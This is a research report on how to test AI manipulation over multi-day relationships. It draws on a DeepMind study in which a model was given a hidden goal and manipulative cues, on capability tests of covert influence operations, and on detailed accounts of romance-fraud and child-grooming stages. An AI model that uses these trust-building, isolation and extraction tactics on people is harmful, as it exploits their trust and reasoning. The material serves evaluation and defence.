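# Measuring AI manipulation over multi-day relationships

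## Manipulation, and how a one-session test measures it

AI manipulation is influence by an AI system on a person's beliefs or behaviour that bypasses or impairs the person's reasoning. Researchers mostly measure it in a single session, in which someone chats with a model, answers a questionnaire and perhaps makes a small choice about money. Frauds that take a person's savings tend to last longer. Suppose a man chats online with a stranger for six days. They talk about his dog, and the stranger remembers to ask how his job interview went. On the seventh day, the stranger mentions an investment that has been doing well and offers to help him put in a small sum. A reviewer who read the first six days' messages one at a time would find nothing objectionable in any of them. The harm comes from their combined effect once the stranger makes the request, which a one-session test can't measure.

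In a one-session test, a person talks to the AI once and researchers measure the outcome straight afterwards. In a multi-day test, the same person and the same AI talk repeatedly over days or weeks. One-session tests are much more developed, and most of the concepts that a multi-day test needs come from them.

### Influence, tactics and harm

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) presents a large one-session test based on definitions that this report also uses. Persuasion is any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. In rational persuasion, the benign kind, the persuader is open about the goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the other person to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that weighing, for example by exploiting a common bias or misrepresenting the facts.

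On this scheme, deception, which means deliberately causing someone to believe something false, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion falls outside manipulation because a blackmailer's victim may reason perfectly well about options that the blackmailer has made terrible.

The friend with the investment tip is plainly a deceiver if the investment is fake, but would still be manipulative if it were real and every statement about it were true. The friend hid a purpose from Monday onwards, and by Sunday was relying on affection to persuade instead of evidence about the investment. Fact-checking the messages would therefore be a poor test of manipulation.

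Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics. Efficacy is how much those tactics change the beliefs or behaviour of the target, the person the AI tries to influence. The two need to be measured separately because either can be high while the other is low. A model might often use guilt trips that nobody heeds, or tell a single lie that nearly everyone believes.

Akbulut and colleagues link each quantity to a kind of harm. Process harm is the wrong done to a person's reasoning by the attempt itself, and it occurs even when the attempt fails. Outcome harm requires the attempt to succeed and the resulting change to go against the target's own interests. If the man ignores Sunday's offer, he has suffered only process harm. Manipulation can also be effective without causing outcome harm. A chatbot that frightens someone into moving his savings to a safer fund has manipulated him effectively,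 but he may well end up better off.

Cases of manipulation also differ in who talks to the target. A fraudster can have an AI pose as a human. An AI product, such as a companion app, can form a bond with a user who knows it is software. Or a human manipulator can ask an AI for help with wording and then send the messages himself. In this last case a human still runs the relationship, so the thing to measure is how much the AI's help adds to what he could have done alone. What follows is mainly about disguised AIs and companion products, because there the model itself has to keep a relationship going.

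### How the DeepMind study works

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, in nine studies with 10,101 participants. They ran one study on each of three domains (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries. They recruited 3,749 participants in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India through crowd-working platforms.

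The researchers first told each participant a cover story. In finance and health, they said they wanted people to try out a new AI platform. In public policy, they presented the work as a partnership with local civic groups. The participant then gave a starting position on a scale from 0 to 100. In finance, this meant dividing a hypothetical $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one; in health, it meant leaning towards one of two food supplements. The researchers had invented the funds, the supplements and the civic groups.

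Next came random assignment to three groups of roughly equal size:

- Under explicit steering, the participant chatted with a model whose instructions gave it a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use particular manipulative cues.
- Under non-explicit steering, the model had the hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions also told it not to invent misinformation or deceive.
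- In the control group there was no AI. Participants turned over a set of cards with short arguments on them.

Each chat had at least five exchanges. The cards were also one-sided, because the researchers had picked them to favour one option. The study therefore compares one-sided chats with one-sided cards, and it cannot show how either would compare with balanced information.

Afterwards, participants gave their position again. If a participant had started on the side that the model or the cards argued for, the researchers counted the belief as strengthened when it moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. If the participant had started on the other side, they counted the belief as flipped when it crossed the midpoint.

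Participants then made two choices. One was whether to make a commitment in principle, by signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial or health adviser. The other involved bonus money. In the policy studies, participants could donate some of their bonus ($3 in the United States). In the health studies, they could trade it for a trial of the supplement. In the finance studies, they received an extra dollar, pound or rupee equivalent, which they could keep or stake on the strategy they had just chosen, believing that it might double or halve. No investment took place, and a debriefing at the end disclosed what had been made up.

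The test is carefully designed for its purpose. Many earlier experiments measured only what people said they believed, and people are less likely to make a choice about real bonus money just to be polite. The sums were small because Akbulut and colleagues deliberately limited the possible harm. They regard inducing real harm in an experiment as indefensible, and any multi-day test faces the same constraint.

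### Cues without matching effects

To measure propensity, the researchers had a second language model check every response in the public policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, raising doubt about the people and institutions around the target, raising doubt about the target's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Under explicit steering, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one cue. Under non-explicit steering, where the model was given a goal but not asked to manipulate anyone, 8.8% did. Rates were higher with simulated participants than with real ones.

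The table gives the main efficacy results as odds ratios. Each ratio is the odds of an outcome among people who talked to the AI divided by the odds among people who read the cards, so a value of 1 means no difference. In each cell, the first number is for explicit steering and the second is for non-explicit steering.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
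| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Bonus money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The researchers counted cues only in the public policy domain, so that is the column to compare with the cue rates. Explicit steering more than tripled the share of responses with a cue there, but the two AI groups did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. For example, 14.7% of participants donated money under explicit steering and 14.6% under non-explicit steering. Across all three domains, the AI groups did not differ significantly in nine of the twelve comparisons. The exceptions were strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief measures in health, where explicit steering did better.

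It would be rash to conclude from this that manipulative cues add little, though that is one possible reading. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive efficacy because it registers any change that follows the conversation, whether a cue or a decent argument caused it. Both AI groups heard plenty of arguments. If the arguments caused most of the change, the cues could have had a real effect that was too small to see. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose large experiments on political persuasion the DeepMind team cites, found that factual richness mattered more than personalisation or model size. That is roughly what one would expect when strangers discuss a policy and have time only for the case for and against it.

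The results for single cues are also hard to interpret. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in the model's direction, while maligning an out-group and raising doubt about the target's surroundings correlated with more. These correlations were not corrected for the number of tests, and they don't show that the cues caused the difference, since the model may appeal to fear more often when a participant is already resisting.

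The judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled. On a harder set, made up of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, its accuracy against human raters fell to 57.3%. Experts and the judge agreed only weakly on a small sample of these (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), and experts agreed with lay raters even less. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably too wide for this unreliability to explain, but the exact percentages are less certain than they look.

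### Why finance stands out

Finance produced the largest effects, but its ratio of 4.76 is so high largely because the finance cards had so little effect. Among finance participants whose starting position already agreed with the model's goal, 49% strengthened it under explicit steering, against 17% of those who read cards. The corresponding figures for explicit steering were higher in public policy (56%) and health (59%). Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the card conditions may explain part of the pattern, and they suggest that a conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details of the funds. Learning about a fund by asking questions is not manipulation, so there is reason for caution in reading the 4.76 as a warning about fraud, even though much fraud ends in a fake investment.

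Flipped beliefs are stronger evidence, and on this measure finance also leads in absolute terms. 65% of participants switched to the fund that the explicitly steered model favoured, compared with 35% for the cards. The effect on behaviour was smaller. About 62% staked some of their extra bonus after talking to the explicitly steered model, compared with 52% after reading the cards. This ten-point difference is a real result, but only a dollar was at stake, and no one knows how the effect would scale to a pension.

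The adviser question shows how much an outcome's meaning depends on its setting. In this study, asking to see a professional adviser counted as a commitment to the strategy the model had promoted, whereas a fraudster would badly want to keep a target from consulting an independent adviser.

The effects were weakest in health, where the model under non-explicit steering was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Participants in the health studies also found the model less knowledgeable, less engaging and more repetitive than participants in other studies did, which the researchers suspect was due to built-in safeguards on health topics. Results also varied by country, and participants in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A safety result from one domain or country is thus weak evidence about another, and Akbulut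 and colleagues name companionship and romance among the contexts that still need study.

Those contexts differ from the tested ones in more than topic. The judge scored propensity one response at a time, so the friendly week from Monday to Saturday would probably get a cue rate of zero. People's enjoyment of talking to the model was an item in the closing survey, but in a relationship that lasts for weeks it could be the main way the model influences them. The final measurements were taken in the same sitting as the chat, so they don't show whether anyone still held the new view a day later.

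Time can also help the target resist. The researchers barred participants in the policy studies from leaving the browser window, so they could not look up the invented civic groups. A man with a week to think can search for the investment's name or mention it to his sister. A multi-day test might therefore find less compliance than a one-session test, and there is no way to know without running one.

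### What law and company policy ask for

Part of the demand for such tests comes from the European Union, whose AI Act bans certain uses of AI in Article 5. According to *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the bans cover systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that makes significant harm reasonably likely.

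"Significant harm" is a difficult standard to test. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's guidelines also call for a plausible causal link from the technique to the change in behaviour, and from that change to the harm. A one-session experiment can examine the start of this chain but has to stop well before the harm. This is one reason Akbulut and colleagues set a lower threshold than the Act's and count process harm separately.

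The guidelines do not treat an emotional bond with software as suspect in itself. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, another law firm's summary, lists companionship systems designed to be more engaging among the examples unlikely to cause significant harm, provided they use no manipulative or deceptive practices. Applying that condition requires distinguishing an engaging companion from a manipulative one, and for a product that people use every day, the evidence would have to come from more than one conversation.

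The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and addresses developers more directly. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), it names four systemic risks that need particular attention: harmful manipulation, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Signatories have to develop scenarios of how each risk could occur in the real world. According to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, the safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. A small firm that builds a companion app on another company's model would normally fall outside it. Article 5 still applies to that firm, because its bans bind deployers of AI systems as well as providers.

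Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model", and severe harm can reasonably be expected to result. The company labels the threshold exploratory. The wording doesn't limit it to one session, and the plural "interactions" fits a relationship at least as well as a single chat. The framework also cites the slower pace of such harm as a reason against the costliest security measures. Because the threshold was written with slow harm in mind, testing for it seems to require more than five exchanges.

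System cards, the safety reports that developers publish alongside new models, show what companies test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside cyber and weapons risks, under dual-use capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) instead describes a test of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. A variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better on it than the earlier Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. The contents of a detailed review, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), indicate that the November card for Mythos 5.2 again has a section on malicious influence campaigns.

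Anthropic also tests how Claude responds to harmful requests over several turns of conversation, and Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessor on the influence operations part. In these conversations, the user is the one trying to manipulate people, and he wants the model's help. The campaign test measures planning and execution. Both tests are reasonable to run before a release, but neither result would help much in predicting whether the model could keep one person's trust for a week and then exploit it.

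## How romance and investment frauds lead a person to pay

Some fraudsters make a living by keeping a stranger's trust for weeks and then exploiting it. In a romance fraud, the fraudster poses as a lover and asks for money, often to deal with an invented emergency. In romance baiting (also known as pig butchering), the fraudster builds a romantic or friendly bond and then steers the target into a fake investment. Romance fraud victims mostly pay to be with someone, while romance baiting victims mostly pay to make a profit, but both crimes follow much the same sequence. A multi-day test of AI manipulation needs a realistic picture of that sequence, including the long stretches when nothing seems wrong.

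### Victims, insiders and recordings

Most of the research relies on victims' accounts. Whitty (2013) interviewed 20 people for *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, usually spending three to five hours with each. Sixteen had lost money, and four had believed in the relationship without paying. Only victims can explain why they trusted someone and what they hoped the money would achieve, but they are less reliable on dates and sums, particularly years later. Interviews also miss people who never realise there was a fraud. *I knew it was a scam* notes that nobody reports a crime they don't believe has occurred. People who stopped replying after three days have little to tell an interviewer, so victims' accounts can't show what share of targets end up paying.

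Insiders know things that victims can't, such as what instructions the fraudsters had and which targets they gave up on. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, along with five victims. The insiders came from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal syndicates house their staff and hold many of them by force. There were 115 low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 insiders ranged from team leaders to money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers made no recordings, to protect the interviewees, so the findings rest on notes. Insiders can also only guess why a particular target paid.

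Recordings preserve the exact words and their order, which people don't remember accurately. Few exist, so Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) made some for *Victim as a Service*. Their system, Chatterbox, built at UC San Diego, uses a language model to play possible victims on social media and waits for strangers to write. Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 accounts that the researchers took for scammers wrote to it, and it talked to 568 of them. Excluding the shortest exchanges, conversations averaged 44 messages over about eight days. The researchers instructed Chatterbox to stall and make excuses so that fraudsters would reveal more of their accounts. The transcripts are good evidence of what fraudsters do early on, but they are weak evidence of how a person comes to pay, because the victim was simulated and never paid.

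### Stage models

Whitty's Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model divides a romance fraud into seven stages:

1. The target hopes to find an ideal partner.
2. The fraudster presents a profile that looks ideal to that target.
3. The fraudster grooms the target, building trust and intimacy until the target seems ready to pay.
4. In the "sting", the fraudster asks for money.
5. The fraud continues with further requests.
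6. In a few cases, when the money has run out, the fraudster pushes the target into sexual acts on a webcam, sometimes with blackmail to follow.
7. The target falls victim again, to the same fraudster or a new one.

Victims do not always go through the stages in order. A fraudster who is refused at the fourth stage goes back to grooming and tries again later, and most victims who reached the last stage had skipped the sixth. The first stage is the target's state of mind, which would not show up in a chat log unless the target mentioned it.

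*Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* (Whitty, 2015) describes five stages: profile, grooming, sting, sexual abuse and revelation. It has no stage for the target's hopes, treats all the requests for money as one stage, and ends when the victim learns the truth. *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?* (Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues, 2023) notes that this is the earlier model, despite its date. It draws on 200 posts by 100 people on a support site, an interview with a British police specialist, and 20 interviews that appear to be the same ones used for the seven-stage model. The agreement between the two models is therefore not independent confirmation of either.

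Gressel and colleagues divide romance baiting into three stages: Hook (contact and filtering), Line (trust-building) and Sinker (financial extraction). These are coarser than Whitty's stages, but have the advantage that an outsider could in principle observe the change from Line to Sinker, because in the compounds a different member of staff takes over the conversation at that point.

### Selection and first contact

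At first, a fraudster only needs a reply. The compounds send opening messages in bulk, often pretending to have the wrong number. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a more selective network, apparently based in Cambodia, whose ChatGPT accounts the company banned. Its operators replied to social media posts by men who seemed to be over 40, often in medical professions. Golf was a favourite subject, and some of the posts were years old.

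Once someone has replied, the fraudster decides whether that person is worth weeks of work. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to learn a target's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, and that the team then decided whether to continue. Workers dropped people who had little money, seldom replied, kept doubting them or did not come to like them.

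This filtering complicates any comparison with an experiment. A random sample of participants would include many people a fraudster would have abandoned within days, so their average compliance would probably understate the danger to the people fraudsters keep pursuing. It could just as easily overstate the success rate per person contacted, because participants have agreed to talk, whereas most people who get a wrong-number message presumably ignore it.

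Fraudsters also check for impostors. They asked for a selfie in a fifth of the Chatterbox conversations. Some tried a code word that Nigerian fraudsters use to recognise one another, to avoid wasting time on another fraudster. The model replied that it was not familiar with the word.

### The move to a private channel

Next, the fraudster must interest the target enough to follow them to another app. In the Chatterbox study, fraudsters asked to move in 63.4% of conversations, and about a third of conversations moved. (One passage of the paper also gives a third for the requests, which looks like a slip.) WhatsApp was the most common destination. Gressel and colleagues explain that moving avoids the first platform's fraud detection and begins to isolate the target.

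Conversations that moved to WhatsApp were much longer, with medians of 55 and 73 messages depending on where they had started, compared with 19 and 21 for those that stayed on the original platform. Conversations that are already going well are more likely to move, so the difference in length doesn't establish that a private channel deepens the relationship. The move isn't suspicious in itself, since many honest people who meet on a dating site soon exchange phone numbers.

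### Building trust

In the trust-building phase, the fraudster needs the target to treat the relationship as real and make it part of their daily routine. Whitty's interviewees described messages every morning and long chats every night. They told the fraudster things they had told nobody else, and often realised only afterwards that the fraudster had shared less in return.

Distance helps fraudsters build intimacy. People who meet through a dating site usually try to see each other within weeks, but a fraudster who claims to be working abroad has a reason to keep writing instead. Whitty connects this to communication researcher Joseph Walther's idea of a hyperpersonal relationship, which is more intimate than it would be face to face. In writing, one person can choose carefully what to show, and the other fills in the gaps with what they hope for. Victims also reread old messages, so a single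 declaration of love can affect them many times.

One 28-day Chatterbox conversation shows how uneventful this phase can look. A supposed Ukrainian beautician wrote to "Jason", a 53-year-old software engineer, on the social network Truth Social. On the fifth day, after only a dozen messages, she suggested moving to another app. She then sent regular morning greetings and talked about meals and exercise. When Jason mentioned his bedtime, she said hers was nearly the same. Bitcoin came up in passing, through a magazine article. By the twelfth day she was pressing him to install a trading app.

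Spokoyny and colleagues had a language model label the trust-building techniques in each conversation. The model labelled friendliness and affinity in 95.7% of them and claims of common ground in 78.5%, but appeals to authority in only 12.9% and scarcity or urgency in 6.7%. The victims in Whitty's research, by contrast, dealt with generals, diplomats and one emergency after another. The crimes differ somewhat, but timing probably explains much of the gap, because most Chatterbox conversations ended long before anyone mentioned payment. False urgency is one of the eight cues that the DeepMind researchers counted in their one-session test. If it tends to arrive late in a real fraud, a low count in the first week would give little assurance that it won't appear later.

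The compounds put most of their labour into these quiet weeks. In a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff worked on contact and trust-building. The other 13% handled extraction, management, money laundering and technical systems. The researchers sometimes apply the 87% figure to scam labour in general, but one division is not enough evidence for that. There is stronger evidence that senior specialists take over once a worker has won the target's trust, which insiders emphasised across all 145 interviews. Extraction is short, and a clumsy operator could waste weeks of preparation.

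### The first payment

Carter, a criminologist who studies the language of fraud, explains in *Inside Romance Frauds* that an immediate demand for money would frighten most people off. The fraudster first has to make the victim feel in control. Towards the end of grooming, some of the fraudsters in Whitty's research asked for a present, such as perfume or a mobile phone, to get the victim to agree to one small request.

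Someone who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. The usual explanation, which goes back to experiments by Freedman and Fraser in 1966, is that people like to behave consistently. Whitty adds that in a romance fraud the first payment is also a commitment to the relationship, so refusing a later request would mean going back on it.

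A small request also helps the fraudster judge whether a target will pay more. A target who sends the perfume may have been ready to send £1,000 anyway, in which case the request revealed that readiness without increasing it. Researchers can't tell from victims' accounts whether the request increased readiness, because either way the victim paid a small sum and then a large one. An experiment could test this by making the small request to a random half of its participants and later making the large request to all of them.

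From the first request onwards, Whitty's five-stage account distinguishes four routes:

- The fraudster asks for small sums and then announces a crisis that needs a large one. Victims reported this route most often.
- The fraudster goes straight to a crisis, such as a car accident or a sick child.
- The target refuses to pay for the crisis, and the fraudster comes down to a smaller sum. One woman saw a request for $2,000 shrink to $300. Salespeople call this the door-in-the-face technique, though Whitty thinks that fraudsters mostly fall back on it without having planned to.
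- The fraudster keeps asking for small sums, sometimes for a couple of years, and no crisis ever comes.

In romance baiting, the first payment is an investment, and the fraudster may never ask for it. Spokoyny and colleagues describe a common approach in which the fraudster talks about investing until the target asks to join in. A test that defines compliance as doing what the partner asks would miss a payment made this way, because the partner never requested it.

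The fraudster then needs to make the investment look safe. The platform displays a profit, and the target can often withdraw a little real money. A cautious person might well invest a small sum first to check that they can get it back, and a successful withdrawal would reassure them.

In a survey for a fraud-prevention campaign run by the banking trade body UK Finance, almost two in five people who had dated someone they met online in the past year said they had been asked for money before meeting in person. More than half of those said they gave or lent the money. Some of the requests were presumably honest, but the survey doesn't show how many.

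### Escalation and obstacles to withdrawal

To get repeated payments, a fraudster needs the target to believe that the reward is close and to have little time to think. One victim in Whitty's research had an hour and a half to find £2,500 for a parcel that supposedly needed new diplomatic seals, so she ran to the bank for an overdraft.

Whitty attributes victims' continued payments partly to the near-win effect. A gambler who gets three lemons and an orange on a slot machine has lost, but the result feels close to a win and encourages another try. In a romance fraud, the victim pays for the lover's plane ticket, then hears that he had an accident on the way to the airport. One woman dressed up for a cocktail party and went to the airport to meet a man who did not exist. The near-win effect fits these stories well, but Whitty did not measure it, and simpler explanations, such as love or the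 wish to recover money already spent, would predict the same behaviour.

In romance baiting, the same point comes when the target tries to withdraw the money. According to Gressel and colleagues, fraudsters respond by inventing a fee, a frozen account or a system error, and each becomes a reason for the target to pay more. OpenAI saw the same excuses in the messages of the network it banned. The balance on the screen could also act as a near win, because the money seems to be there and the target seems to need only to pay a fee to get it.

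In Whitty's interviews, victims described asking for proof and receiving forged boarding passes and official-looking letters. One wondered why an American general would fly with a Nigerian airline, and the fraudster had an answer. The elaboration likelihood model, a standard theory, holds that people can be persuaded either by thinking a message through or by superficial cues such as the speaker's attractiveness. Earlier writers had assumed that fraud works through such cues, but Whitty found that this fitted her interviews poorly. She prefers an explanation based on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people can relieve by explaining one of them away.

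Most of Whitty's interviewees said that a friend or relative had warned them and that they had dismissed the warning. A man who has a week to think about an investment has time to ask his sister about it, but this may not protect him, because by then he may badly want her to be wrong. Whitty's sample exaggerates how often people dismiss warnings, however, because those who listened and left early would mostly not have been interviewed.

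### Repeat victimisation

A fraudster can deceive someone again even after that person learns of the fraud, if they still want the relationship or their money back. Some victims heard from a person posing as a police officer, who claimed to have arrested the culprit and offered to return their savings for a fee. Others heard from the fraudster, who confessed and claimed to have since fallen in love with them. According to Whitty, most victims who learned the truth from the police went back to the same fraud or entered a new one. One man had fallen for the scam more than 40 times. Criminals also sell each other lists of past victims, which makes those people easier to find.

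For some victims, losing the relationship hurt more than losing the money, even when they had mortgaged a house. Learning that a partner was false does not necessarily end the attachment, so if researchers deceive participants for days, a debriefing may not put things right.

### How long it takes

The available figures mix days with message counts, and they describe different steps.

| Step | Timing | Source |
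|---|---|---|
| First mention of another app | Median of 11 messages | Spokoyny and colleagues |
| Proposal to change app | Often within a few days | OpenAI |
| Declaration of love | One to two weeks | Whitty |
| Pressure to install a trading app | Day 12 of one conversation | Spokoyny and colleagues |
| Payment account or cryptocurrency address | Medians of 70 and 74 messages | Spokoyny and colleagues |
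| End of grooming | A couple of weeks to a year | Whitty |

Whitty's range is the closest evidence here on the time from first contact to first payment. At the fast end, a woman who had known her fraudster for about a month sent more than £90,000 over a single weekend. (The five-stage paper gives about £70,000 for what seems to be the same case.) At the slow end, some victims took over a year to pay. An earlier study by Rege, which Whitty cites, put the bonding period at six to eight months. These figures don't show how payment times are distributed, so they give no basis for treating the middle of the range as typical.

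One interviewee had contact with two fraudsters. He gave up on one, who asked for money after two weeks, but trusted the other, who waited more than a year to ask. Whitty infers that knowing about the scam does not always explain why someone avoids paying, and that more skilful grooming makes a person more likely to be deceived. The case also suggests that a fraudster's patience may matter, though one person's experience can't establish this.

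The true wait before a fraudster gives payment details is probably longer than the Chatterbox medians of 70-odd messages, because those medians cover only the conversations that got that far. Fraudsters gave a cryptocurrency address in just 2.9% of conversations and a Cash App account in 3.7%, and a fraudster who would have waited until message 300 would usually have dropped out of the data first. At Chatterbox's average pace of just under six messages a day, 74 messages would take about 13 days. Jason's beautician pressed him to install the app at a similar point, on the twelfth day. A one-week experiment would therefore cover contact, the change of app and some trust-building, but many real fraudsters would not have mentioned a payment by then.

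### Psychological abuse as an alternative description

Lazarus and colleagues reviewed 26 empirical studies of online romance fraud from 2000 to 2021 and found that the field was dominated by the model of Whitty, who co-wrote nine of them. The reviewers object that the model closely resembles Nigerian advance-fee fraud, in which a victim pays small sums in the hope of a large one, and that it neglects the West African scholars who had already studied that crime. They also find it too psychological, because it explains fraud through the individual victim and gives little attention to the conditions that produce fraudsters. Because the model is based on victims' experiences, it offers little insight into how offenders think. Only two of the 26 studies, both from Ghana, had engaged with offenders directly and in depth.

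The complaint about credit would not by itself change the sequence of events. The other objections matter more in practice, and the later interviews with insiders support them. A victim who felt that a fraudster had lost interest could not have known that the fraudster had a strict quota, faced violence for missing it, and had orders to drop people who replied slowly.

Other research questions whether a chain of stages is the right description. *Understanding Romance Fraud* (Cross, Dragiewicz and Richards, 2018) analyses interviews with 21 Australian victims using a concept of psychological abuse from research on domestic violence. According to a summary by Lazarus and colleagues, the study found eight of the nine types of abuse in an existing classification. These included isolation, degradation, emotional withdrawal, and affection that depended on the victim's behaviour. *Distort, Extort,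 Deceive and Exploit* (Carter, 2021) examines the language of a single case in detail. The fraudster presented the demands for money as health needs and urged secrecy for the sake of the relationship. Carter compares this to coercive control, a pattern of domination that need not involve violence.

On this view, the request for money is part of a pattern of control that may have begun much earlier and that continues between payments. Whitty's own material includes fraudsters who threatened to end the relationship if the money did not arrive, and one woman who paid after such a break and reconciliation. The two descriptions are compatible, since a fraudster can isolate someone gradually while moving from greetings to investments, but they suggest different measurements. A researcher who follows the stages would record when the first request came and whether the target paid. One who follows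 Cross or Carter would also record whether the target has stopped seeing friends, hides the relationship from family, or feels anxious when a message is late.

A drawback of the broader view is that conditional affection and a preference for secrecy also occur in many relationships that involve no fraud. Researchers would need to compare suspected cases with ordinary relationships before treating these signs as evidence of manipulation.

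### AI in working scam operations

From late 2024 into 2025, Gressel and colleagues added questions about AI to their interviews. All 34 insiders they interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT daily. The routine uses were translating, polishing the tone of messages, and drafting replies from the chat history. Operators also used face-swapping software for the brief video calls that some targets demanded. Other uses were still at the trial stage, such as having a model vary the opening messages or help one worker answer several targets at once.

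OpenAI's account of the Cambodian network agrees with this. Its operators mostly translated between Chinese and the target's language, and sometimes asked for a reply in the voice of an invented young woman, whose biography they supplied. The company also reports many failed attempts, including some in which targets recognised the scam and told the operators to leave them alone. Some conversations mentioned transactions of thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could see only the text that passed through its models and could not confirm that anyone paid. A conversation with Chatterbox also showed a sign of the same practice, when a fraudster who wrote in Chinese apparently sent it a request, meant for a language model, to improve a sentence.

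In all these cases a human ran the relationship and AI helped with the wording. None of the insiders reported an AI that handled all of the trust-building or ran a complete fraud. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model by the message. That comparison dates from 2025 at the latest and may no longer hold. Gressel and colleagues expect automation to spread as prices fall and police raids make large compounds riskier. They ran a seven-day experiment to test whether an AI could build trust alone.

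Even then, they expect senior staff to handle the extraction phase themselves. If they are right, the company whose model carried on the earlier conversations might see weeks of attentive messages in its logs and no request for money.

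## What research on child grooming adds

Grooming means building trust and access in order to exploit someone later. Anyone trying to protect a child has to recognise it before the exploitation happens, when there may be nothing to see except an adult being kind. For more than twenty years, researchers have tried to break this gradual process into items that an observer could see and count, and some have checked their items against experts, victims and chat logs. A multi-day test of AI manipulation needs similar items, and this research also shows how easily they can mislead.

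### O'Connell's online stages

Many studies of online grooming start from a model in O'Connell (2003), *A typology of cybersexploitation and online grooming practices*. According to *From Vulnerable to Resilient* (2026), O'Connell developed it through five years of research that included participant observation. Black, Wollis and colleagues (2015), in *A linguistic analysis of grooming strategies of online child sex offenders*, summarise it as five stages:

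1. Friendship forming: the offender makes contact and learns about the child through small talk.
2. Relationship forming: the offender discusses school, family and friends, and acts as a sympathetic listener.
3. Risk assessment: the offender asks where the child is and when the parents are out, to judge the chance of getting caught.
4. Exclusivity: the offender presents the relationship as special and encourages the child to keep it secret.
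5. Sexual stage: the offender becomes open about the aim and may propose a meeting.

Some later accounts have six stages. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone*, for example, lists the attempt to meet as a separate last stage.

Much of this resembles the fraud models. The small talk also helps select targets, and the risk assessment is similar to fraudsters' use of selfies and code words to check for impostors. Unlike Whitty's model, O'Connell's gives secrecy its own stage. This is useful for a test because evaluators can see a partner urging secrecy before the partner asks for anything.

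Accounts differ on how strictly O'Connell meant the order of the stages. Powell, Casey and Rouse (2021), in *Online child sexual offenders' language use in real-time chats*, describe the model as a linear progression. *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (2012) reports that O'Connell thought the stages might not be sequential, and that their order, frequency and extent could vary from chat to chat. If so, the transcript studies that found no fixed order are evidence against a stricter model than the one O'Connell proposed.

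### The Sexual Grooming Model

The Sexual Grooming Model, which covers in-person grooming, is the most systematic attempt to choose and check items. In the first four of its five stages, the offender selects a vulnerable child, gains access to the child and isolates them, builds trust with the child and the surrounding adults, and gradually desensitises the child to sexual content and touch. The fifth stage, maintenance, follows the abuse, when the offender tries to keep the child silent and continue the abuse.

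To find out which behaviours belong to these stages, Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor (2020), in *Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers*, collected 77 candidates from 51 articles and books. They invited 44 people who had written on the subject to rate every stage and behaviour from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (very relevant), and 18 did. The researchers kept the items that at least 14 of these 18 experts rated 3 or 4. This corresponds to a content validity index, the share of experts giving those ratings, of at least 0.78.

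All five stages and 42 of the behaviours passed easily. Every expert rated giving the child attention as relevant, but only ten said the same of babysitting or giving the child lifts home, so those two were dropped. The experts also assigned behaviours to stages, and most agreed with the researchers' scheme on 39 of the 42. They split evenly between access and trust on two others, being charming and arranging activities without other adults, so the line between those stages is unclear even in theory.

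This procedure establishes content validity, meaning that experts agree the items belong to the concept. It doesn't show that offenders do these things or that other adults don't. Winters and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have endorsed items because the items came from their own literature, but point out that the experts rejected nearly half the list. Even so, the 42 items they kept could still reflect a shared mistake.

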